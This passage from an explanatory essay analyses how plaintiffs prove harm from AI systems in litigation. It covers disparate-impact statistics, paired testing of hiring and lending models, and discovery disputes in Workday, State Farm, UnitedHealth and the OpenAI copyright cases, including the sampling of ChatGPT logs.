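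Similarly, showing that a patient's record was in the training data doesn't prove that the model ever revealed it to anyone. The woman in the ibuprofen case would find it even harder to prove causation. Suppose her expert got the chatbot to reproduce a forum post that recommended ibuprofen to people on blood-pressure tablets. The company could reply that the model was also trained on thousands of correct warnings, and that nobody knows which texts produced the answer she received. To test whether the post was responsible, her expert would have to train the same model without it and ask her question again, which only the company could realistically do.

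## Statistics on how groups of people were treated

A job applicant rejected by a screening tool usually has no conversation to save and no way to query the tool, which runs behind an employer's website. One rejection also proves little, because employers turn most applicants away. But if the tool passes one group far more often than another, those results may support a discrimination claim even if nobody outside the company has examined the model.

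### The steps of a disparate impact claim

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Mahon Scoles (2026) explains how plaintiffs prove disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Once the plaintiff has linked a specific practice to a substantial disparity, the defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect. Employment law follows a similar sequence.

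Plaintiffs sometimes lose because they compare the wrong groups. In a Florida case, the owner of an affordable housing complex challenged the city's utility rates by comparing the share of minority households in the complex with the share in the whole city. The appeals court instead wanted to compare the share of the city's minority residents who lived in the affected buildings with the share of its other residents who did. In another case, tenants made a suitable comparison and survived a motion to dismiss. Their mobile home park demanded immigration papers from every resident, a policy ten times as likely to harm Latinos as other people.

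Courts disagree about how a plaintiff must link a practice to a disparity. Most accept a large statistical gap in the complaint, though the plaintiff may need more evidence later. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also requires proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, rather than an existing demographic pattern. It rejected claims against landlords who refused housing vouchers, because the landlords had not caused the area's voucher holders to belong mostly to protected groups. This reading would defeat many claims about AI, since a model trained on past decisions often reproduces existing inequalities.

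The defendant must support its justification with evidence, but the practice doesn't have to be indispensable. The defence is easier in age discrimination cases, where the Supreme Court held in 2005 that an employer need only have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory method was available.

Where the law allows the plaintiff to propose an alternative, an outsider may struggle to find one. Mahon Scoles cites computer science research suggesting that developers can nearly always build a less discriminatory model with a similar error rate. But an expert would probably need the company's data to show this for a particular tool. Courts also disagree about whether the alternative must work equally well.

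Plaintiffs can now expect less help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Derek Mobley in his lawsuit against Workday. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

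### A worked example

Suppose a tool passes 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of 1,000 in group B. The pass rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's rate is 0.75 times group A's. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. For that, an expert divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying pass rate:

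(0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 6.7

Here 0.525 is the pass rate for both groups combined. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as too large to attribute to chance, and this gap is far larger.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If each group had only 20 applicants and the tool passed 12 from one group and 9 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be less than one standard error. With 100,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 50% and 49.5%, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, but the ratio would be 0.99, a difference few judges would call substantial.

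Neither measure explains why the groups fared differently. Suppose some of the applicants in the first example held a professional licence:

| Applicants | Group A passed | Group B passed |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 525 of 700 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Without a licence | 75 of 300 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Among licence holders, the tool passed both groups at the same rate, and the same was true among people without a licence. The entire gap arose because 70% of group A had a licence and only 40% of group B did. If the law requires a licence for the job, the employer has a good defence. But if the licence has little to do with the work, the table helps the plaintiffs, because it shows which criterion caused the disparity, and they can propose dropping it as the less discriminatory alternative.

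Real applicants differ in many ways, so experts use regression to estimate the gap in outcomes between people from different groups who have the same recorded qualifications. The two sides argue about which qualifications to include. Adjusting for past performance ratings, for example, would hide discrimination if biased managers had given the ratings.

### Paired tests

A paired test avoids the problem of different qualifications because the tester invents the applicants. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for one trait, usually signaled by the name, and repeats this many times. In an experiment on human employers, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned names to about 5,000 résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

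Only the pairs with different results show a preference. Suppose a tester submits 500 pairs, and the tool passes both applications in 250 of them and neither in 190. In 40 pairs it passes only the application with the white-sounding name, and in 20 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The pass rates differ by 20 out of 500, or four percentage points. Dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum gives 20/√60, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the name probably affected the results.

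Researchers have tested for bias in AI models that an employer or lender might use. For *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on more than 500 résumés and had three open models match them to job descriptions. White-associated names had a statistically detectable advantage in 85.1% of the tests, but that figure doesn't measure how many applicants would lose an interview.

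For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues varied the stated race and credit score on real loan applications and asked language models for a decision. With GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the model to use no bias virtually eliminated the gap in approvals. A plaintiff could cite a result like that as evidence that a less discriminatory alternative was easy to adopt.

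The direction of the bias can change with the model and the prompt. When Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several commercial and open models realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). A test of a general model is therefore weak evidence about a hiring product built on it, unless the tester can reproduce the vendor's instructions. Sending matched applications through a real employer's website would give better evidence, though the tester would see only the final outcome and might not know which tool had produced it.

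Paired tests can also miss the disparities that disparate impact law covers. In the licence example, changing only the name would make no difference, yet the tool would still pass group B much less often. A tool that compares skills could ignore names and birth dates and still put older people at a disadvantage, perhaps because they describe the same skill in older terms. To detect such disparities, plaintiffs need results for real applicants.

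### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley's case has progressed further on group claims than most. In May 2025 the court granted preliminary certification of his age claim as a collective action, which other people must opt in to join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations." Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice of the suit.

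Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court rejected this argument because Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The court also found that the applicants' varying qualifications didn't matter, because their shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

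That reasoning only postpones the problem in the licence example. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard for preliminary certification is low, and that employers typically ask the court to undo it after discovery, when the judge examines the evidence more closely. By then the plaintiffs will need pass rates by age. People who opt in can report their own results, but those who believe a tool treated them unfairly are more likely to join, so their rejection rate isn't a reliable estimate of everyone's.

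The plaintiffs have struggled to get better figures. Workday said that no evaluation data existed for its matching tool, but then withheld internal bias audits as privileged. These positions are hard to reconcile unless "evaluation data" has a very narrow meaning. Workday also said it no longer had access to the dataset its lawyers had used for the audit. It suggested that the plaintiffs buy applicant data from other vendors or use the training data it had agreed to produce. As Cen and colleagues point out, that training data appears to show how a model learned about skills, whereas a disparate impact analysis requires data on who applied, how they scored and who advanced.

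On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday on both main categories of data. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also refused to make Workday hand over applicant data, because a party must produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contract gives its customers ownership of that data (the law firm CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs were partly to blame, since they had never filed the extra briefing that Beeler requested when the dispute first arose.

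Mahon Scoles argues that fears about discovery in AI cases are overstated, because protective orders can keep trade secrets confidential and judges usually grant properly justified requests. Mobley is a serious counterexample. Secrecy did not decide the May ruling, and a protective order gives nobody a right to privileged data or to files that belong to someone else. The plaintiffs can cite the ruling to employers who refer them back to Workday, but they may have to collect records from one employer at a time.

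The court later let part of the case continue after another motion to dismiss, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court allowed new allegations about proxies for disability, but dismissed a new theory of race discrimination and a claim against Workday as a direct employer. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated.

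### Huskey v. State Farm

In their case against State Farm, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn cited a survey that found a 39% difference in extra paperwork between Black and white homeowners. The survey also found that white homeowners were almost a third more likely than Black homeowners to have a claim processed within a month. In September 2023 the court held that these figures, together with an explanation of how algorithms can become biased, made a disparate impact claim plausible.

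The survey is much weaker as proof at trial. It relied on what policyholders reported, and people with simple claims can expect less paperwork whatever their race. It also measured State Farm's whole claims process, so it couldn't separate the effect of software from that of employees.

The first phase of discovery could not fill these gaps because it did not cover claims data. The magistrate judge observed that "Plaintiff does not know if any of these tools actually exist" and that the court didn't know either, so he reserved claims data for the second phase, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. This was a reasonable way to avoid an enormous search for something that might not exist, but it meant that even about 14,700 pages of documents couldn't show whether Black claimants had waited longer for comparable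 claims. Discovery was still under way in February 2026.

State Farm argues that even full claims data would not justify a class action. It relies on *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over decisions that local managers had made at their own discretion. State Farm says its employees judge each claim individually, so a gap in the totals couldn't show that the tools were the cause. According to The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees 'a Lot of Fraud,' Black Customers See Discrimination* (2023), a judge in an earlier race discrimination suit against the company found an analysis of Illinois claims data insufficient by itself to form a class.

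The plaintiffs have asked for each tool's inputs and outputs on every claim. An expert could use these to compare similar claims that scored just above and just below the cutoff at which a tool flags possible fraud. If employees judged each claim independently of the flag, both groups should face about the same paperwork and delay. A sudden jump in either at the cutoff would be good evidence that the flag affected how claims were handled, though the expert would still have to connect the flags to race.

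### The 90% error rate in Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing facilities after hospital stays. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Accounts of the case often cite an error rate of about 90% for nH Predict. Cen and colleagues attribute the figure to public reporting, but it comes from the plaintiffs' November 2023 complaint, which alleges that internal reviewers or federal administrative judges reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed.

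This is a success rate on appeal, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% figure may be too low for these patients. It matches a count by KFF, a health policy research group, for Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage in 2022, KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed about 10% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and about 83% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. With these figures, the error rate could still be anywhere between about 8% and 98%.

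People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the overall error rate. But some patients may be too ill to appeal even when they are right. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends in records the insurer hadn't seen, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable.

A random sample of all denials avoids this selection problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed such a sample from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the refused authorisations met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many kinds of care, so 13% isn't an estimate of nH Predict's error rate, but it shows that an error rate can be far from the success rate on appeal. The Lokken plaintiffs could ask for a similar sample of nursing-facility denials and have independent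 doctors review it.

Comparing denial rates before and after an insurer adopts a program doesn't depend on appeals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes in those years could have contributed to it. The court ordered documents going back to 2017, which should help the plaintiffs find out what else changed.

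### When the company says a human decided

UnitedHealth's main defence, stated in the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), is that its physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions. Companies in several of these cases make a similar argument. Workday has compared its tool to a spreadsheet that carries out an employer's instructions. The court rejected this argument at the complaint stage because Mobley had alleged that the software screened out candidates automatically. In the Michigan unemployment fraud cases, officials instead blamed the software for decisions they had enforced, and an appeals court rejected that argument too.

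The defence worked for CoreLogic because the courts treated the landlord, not the tenant-screening software, as the one who decided. Yet the landlord had set the software to hide the details of criminal records from its leasing staff, who saw only that it had found a record. Those employees therefore had little information with which to exercise any discretion the landlord formally kept. In a similar suit, another court let claims proceed against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, because its program actually recommended whether to accept or decline the applicant.

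In the Canadian case *Mehrara v. Canada*, the defence also blocked access to evidence. Immigration officials described their Chinook software as a way of displaying visa applicants' information to the officers who made the decisions. The court accepted this and considered the officers' working notes only marginally relevant, so the applicant couldn't investigate whether the display, or its ready-made reasons for refusal, had influenced the officer.

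The Lokken plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth for breach of contract, alleging that it had used AI to make claim decisions instead of the "clinical services staff" and "physicians" promised in its coverage documents. Federal Medicare law displaced several of their other claims, but Judge John Tunheim let this one proceed in February 2025 because it depended on whether UnitedHealth had kept its promise. Evidence about who actually made the decisions therefore became central to the case.

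UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and on March 9, 2026 it ordered the company to produce a broad range of documents:

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Its design, purpose and use, and the names of its developers | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
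| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of medical directors and care coordinators who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Files of the internal AI review board on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital stays | Overall value, revenue and profits |

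The court's order excluded the data, rules, source code and guidelines. It also excluded policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth had sworn that it didn't use nH Predict. Cen and colleagues list only the first four exclusions and say the court granted everything else.

Staff records may be more useful than the source code. STAT, a health news site, reported in November 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected. If evaluations and disciplinary files confirm this, they would be strong evidence that physicians had little freedom to disagree with the program. Records showing that physicians often overruled it would support UnitedHealth.

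A judge gave UnitedHealth an extension to April 29 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on its regulated rates.

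A claim that a company broke a promise can succeed only if the company made one, and few job applicants have anything like an insurance contract. The patients also still face the problem of causation. Even if they prove that nH Predict made the decisions, UnitedHealth can argue that a physician would have ended their care on the same day.

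## Training data, internal documents and chat logs obtained by court order

A plaintiff who reaches discovery can use Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to get evidence that no outside test provides, including training data, internal documents and other people's conversations with the model. A court applied this rule when it decided which files UnitedHealth had to hand over.

### Relevance, proportionality and secrecy

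The requested material must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, though it doesn't have to be admissible as evidence. The request must also be proportional. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Unequal access should count in favour of anyone suing over a closed model, but it also places nearly all of that burden on the company.

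The lawyers must try to settle a dispute over documents themselves before asking a judge to order a party to hand them over. In federal court, a magistrate judge usually decides. The district judge can overturn that decision only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so the magistrate judge's ruling tends to stand.

The judge can issue a protective order to keep trade secrets and private information confidential. It typically restricts the material to the lawyers and approved experts, forbids them to use it outside the case, and requires them to return or destroy it afterwards. This largely answers the objection that discovery would reveal secrets to competitors. But the next person to sue the same company may have to start again, because the first plaintiff's lawyers can't pass on what they found.

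Access to a large body of data can take several forms:

| Form of access | What the plaintiff's experts can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Run any search and repeat it later | Greatest risk of a leak, and the experts need computers that can handle the data |
| Secured inspection machine | Search the data on a computer the company controls | Slow, and the company decides what software the experts can use |
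| Search run by the developer | Study whatever the agreed search terms find | The experts can't see what the search missed |
| Random sample | Estimate how often something happens | May contain few or no examples of a rare event |

Courts used sampling long before chatbots. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination suit, many of the emails the plaintiff wanted were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. Cen and colleagues recount that the court first used a sample to estimate how valuable the emails would be. It then allowed the restoration but made the plaintiff pay part of the cost.

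### Searching OpenAI's training data

The lawsuits by the New York Times, other news publishers and book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft now proceed together in New York as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery. To examine evidence in discovery, the parties have tried inspection machines, searches by OpenAI and random sampling.

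In February 2024, the Times asked for records of its articles in the training data. That September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where their experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. According to The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country and were disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week. The publishers say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches while they were running.

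In November 2024, the publishers lost all the programs and search results they had stored on one of the two virtual machines. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours on the search by then. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said the publishers had handled the machine improperly. Cen and colleagues rightly point out that, whoever was at fault, the arrangement left the publishers to do the technical work and bear the risk of mistakes on a system that only OpenAI knew well.

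The publishers then tried to make OpenAI do the work by sending it requests for admission, each of which asked it to admit or deny a particular fact. OpenAI replied that it had received nearly 500 million of them. The eventual solution was for OpenAI to search its data both for web addresses belonging to the publishers, such as pages on nytimes.com, and for overlapping six-word sequences from each article.

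Each method can find some articles that the other misses. An address search misses an article that another website has republished, but a word search can find it. Both can miss a paraphrase or a very short excerpt. A word search can also miss a lightly edited copy. If someone changes every sixth word, no six-word sequence survives, although five-sixths of the words are the same.

A word search can also match text that wasn't copied from the work in question. "At the end of the day" is a common six-word phrase, and hundreds of newspapers may print the same sentence from a president's speech. A single match therefore proves almost nothing, and the parties need a rule for how much overlap counts as a copy.

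When the Times and the Daily News group asked for summary judgment in September 2026, they relied only on articles that met two strict conditions after quotations were removed, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A copy with every sixth word changed would fail, because only half of the three-word sequences would remain intact. The publishers leave such doubtful cases to a jury. This is sensible, because one false match could make a judge distrust millions of correct ones.

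The publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend that it trained on only 6.3 million of them, which leaves about 4.5 million without evidence of copying. The searches may have missed some of those articles, and OpenAI may never have collected others.

The search for copies has become less important in the authors' case. OpenAI (2026) does not dispute, for the purposes of its own summary judgment motion, that it trained some models on one or more of the plaintiffs' books. It argues that this was fair use.

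### The fight over 20 million conversations

Training data can show what OpenAI copied, but the publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT's users received. They first requested 1.4 billion conversation logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that its costs would rise with every additional record and proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

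OpenAI then changed its position, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Its privacy argument was reasonable, since the publishers' own expert had estimated that at most 0.006% of the sample was relevant. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) called the order for the full sample overbroad and asked for a narrower approach.

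But a search for matching words would miss summaries and paraphrases, which the publishers also complained about. It would also prevent the publishers' experts from checking OpenAI's work. The conversations without copying are evidence too, because nobody can verify a rate of copying without seeing the rest of the sample.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on November 7, 2025, and refused to reconsider on December 2. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it had removed identifying details and a protective order covered the data. She also asked why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them.

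Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery. That point may help other plaintiffs most, since a company can nearly always propose less burdensome discovery.

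The publishers won the order but did not immediately get usable evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called this version "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the end of fact discovery.

OpenAI and Microsoft, in turn, sought more than 80,000 logs from an internal AI tool at the Times to show that people use OpenAI's models in ways that don't infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times’ Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025). The Times objected that this was disproportionate, and OpenAI cited that objection in court when resisting the order for 20 million logs. If the woman in the ibuprofen case asks for strangers' conversations, she should expect the company to ask for all of hers.

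### The 88 million earlier conversations

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

The filter compares the model's replies, as it generates them, with an index of passages from the training data. OpenAI chose those passages by testing internally for text that its models were more likely to repeat. Conversations from after the filter was introduced therefore show how the whole product behaved, and may be weak evidence of how often the model would have copied without the filter. Earlier logs could help to show that.

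The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million of these conversations and removed personal details from them. OpenAI resisted producing them in early 2026, then said in May that they had been available on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. Such a machine is of limited use without an index of its contents. If OpenAI is right, the publishers had spent months fighting for a dataset that was already on a machine they could search.

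### What 24 reproductions in 20 million means

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Because the sample is random, at least in principle, the expert can also estimate the rate among all the conversations it represents. The usual method for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which describes how much such counts vary by chance. For a count of 24, it gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 36, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

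In ten billion conversations, 1.2 per million would be about 12,000 reproductions, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 18,000.

How to interpret these numbers depends on what the expert counted. Where OpenAI reports the result, it doesn't say how long a passage had to be to count as a verbatim reproduction, and instead cites a separate statement of facts. The longest verbatim passages it mentions had 29 and 43 words. The count therefore seems to include passages shorter than the about 37 words usually needed to show memorization, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have lowered it by ignoring short passages. But counting only verbatim text leaves out close summaries and passages in which the model changed a few words.

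OpenAI used a broader definition in the authors' case, where its expert looked for "verbatim or near-verbatim" passages from 212 books. He found 14 in the same sample. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI also says that none amounted to more than 0.017% of a book. That seems inconsistent with the longest passage, because 122 words is more than 0.017% of any book shorter than about 700,000 words. One of the figures may be wrong, so the authors' lawyers have good reason to check the expert's underlying data.

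The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. OpenAI says those working for the Times and the Daily News group arrived at 1.1 per million, almost the same as its own figure. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the sample is sound and whether verbatim copying is the right thing to count.

The publishers argue that the sample is unrepresentative. They say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had kept deleting logs, and that the remaining redactions hide website names and other terms they need to search for. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied that the publishers were complaining about routine discovery practices and misdescribing events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

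The replacements alone probably can't explain the low count. If the two million missing conversations had contained reproductions at ten times the rate in the rest, the original sample would have had about 46 instead of 24, or 2.3 per million. For the overall rate to reach even 100 per million, the rate in the missing conversations would have to be more than 800 times as high as in the others.

The publishers argue more convincingly that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which is when it would be most likely to draw on a current article. The sample also ends in November 2024, only weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT search. Whatever the logs show about copying from training data, they are a poor guide to what happens when today's ChatGPT reads a news site and answers from it. Anderson Kill notes that the logs also exclude temporary chats, deleted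 chats and business accounts.

OpenAI can argue that its summaries are lawful because copyright doesn't protect facts. Judge Stein has already held that a summary doesn't infringe copyright if it shares only facts and ideas with an article. The publishers can still argue that some summaries borrow an article's wording or structure, but a count of verbatim passages can't settle whether they do.

The 88 million earlier logs do not seem to have revealed as much copying as the publishers might have hoped. OpenAI reports that the authors' side found 31 reproductions in 108 million conversations, apparently the earlier and later sets combined. Even if all 31 came from the earlier logs, the rate there would be about 0.35 per million, half what OpenAI's expert found in the later sample. In the news cases, the parties' experts identified 68 alleged reproductions across 108 million conversations. These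 comparisons are rough because the experts used different methods. They also provide little evidence about web search because, according to the publishers, none of the 78 million earlier conversations used it.

Discovery also gave the publishers' experts non-public models to test. According to OpenAI, they sent more than 250 million prompts and partly reproduced fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested, recovering on average less than 4.4% of each. OpenAI presents this as evidence that even extreme efforts to reproduce the works fail, which may help its fair use defense because nobody would read the news this way. But a small percentage can still mean many memorized passages, since the Times alone claims roughly six million articles, and 2.6% of those is more than 150,000.

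OpenAI's expert also ran an ordinary test with prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 replies. By the rule of three, that result rules out only rates above about 44 per million, and the evidence is even weaker because the test used repeated prompts about each article. The 24 cases in the logs give a far more precise estimate of the rate.

All this supports OpenAI's claim that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news articles word for word. Passages of a few dozen words are poor substitutes for the articles. But the count is irrelevant to whether OpenAI copied the articles for training, which is the main focus of the publishers' September 2026 brief. The publishers asked for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs against Microsoft but not OpenAI, because they thought the court should rule on their complaint about the logs before deciding that question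 for OpenAI.

### How large a sample needs to be

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over song lyrics, the sample was five million records. The news publishers cited it in the argument over the 20 million, noting that the law firm Latham & Watkins represented both OpenAI and Anthropic. Five million may seem ample, but the right number depends on how rare the event is. If the true rate were 1.2 per million, samples of different sizes would typically give these results:

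| Sample size | Expected reproductions | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| 20 million | 24 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| 120 million | 144 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Increasing the sample from five to 20 million chat logs makes the estimate much more useful. A sample of 120 million would narrow it further, but a rate of 1.4 per million instead of 1.8 is unlikely to change a judge's decision on fair use. On this evidence, OpenAI's objection to the larger sample was reasonable in the Times case.

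Smaller publishers have more to gain from a large sample. The rate OpenAI reports for The Intercept, a news site, is about two reproductions in 108 million conversations. A sample of five million would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Users probably ask for song lyrics more often than old news articles, so five million records may be enough for the music publishers.

A random sample would be a poor fit for the woman in the ibuprofen case. If one conversation in a million involves someone on blood-pressure tablets asking about ibuprofen, a sample of 20 million would contain only about 20 such conversations. A search like the one OpenAI proposed and the court rejected in the copyright case would serve her better. The company could search a much larger set of logs for the drug names, remove identifying details, and give her expert a random selection of the results. She would still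 need to check the search terms, because many users write "Advil" or misspell the name of their tablets.

### What internal documents add

To show what the company's staff knew and which safer options they rejected, plaintiffs need emails, meeting notes, test reports and drafts.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors lost on fair use, the court excluded Meta's raw data from part of discovery. Cen and colleagues report that this data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". But the plaintiffs obtained records of how Meta had acquired the books. Staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. After the licensing effort stalled, the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta used books from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated works. One engineer had written that torrenting from a company laptop didn't feel right.

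The licensing discussions showed that Meta had considered paying for books, which outsiders could not have learned by prompting its model. Even if a model recites a page of a novel, that doesn't show whether its developer considered paying for the book. The discussions also showed that Meta had an alternative to using books without a license, though Meta could respond that buying rights one publisher at a time had proved impractical.

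The authors lost on fair use despite the records, but the records mattered more to a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other people. That claim survived the ruling. The file-sharing software Meta used can upload pieces of a file while downloading it.

Records of this kind had a much larger effect in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where they showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The plaintiffs had no evidence of copied passages in Claude's replies, so their case depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books.

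The authors suing OpenAI are now making the same argument. The Authors Guild (2026) says it and the other plaintiffs have asked the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books, as well as by copying them for training. OpenAI acknowledges in its brief that it used collections from Library Genesis to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but says it used none of them to train the later models in the case.

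The news publishers found a similar record. According to PPC Land, OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development. If OpenAI used the collection for a commercial product, the licence would be strong evidence that it knew the Times had not agreed to commercial use. OpenAI could answer that it was doing research at the time.

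What a company knew can also affect the damages. US copyright law normally limits statutory damages to $30,000 for each work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 212 books in the authors' case, the maximum would rise from about $6.4 million to $31.8 million. The difference would be far larger if the court let the authors represent a class of writers.

In the same March 2026 order that covered the 88 million logs, Wang told OpenAI to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. Elon Musk's lawyers had already used entries from it in his separate suit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. A private journal can be unusually good evidence of what an executive believed at the time, because he didn't write it for a court. It can also mislead, because people use journals to try out ideas they later abandon. The order establishes only that parts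 of the journal are worth examining, not that Brockman thought the copying was unlawful.

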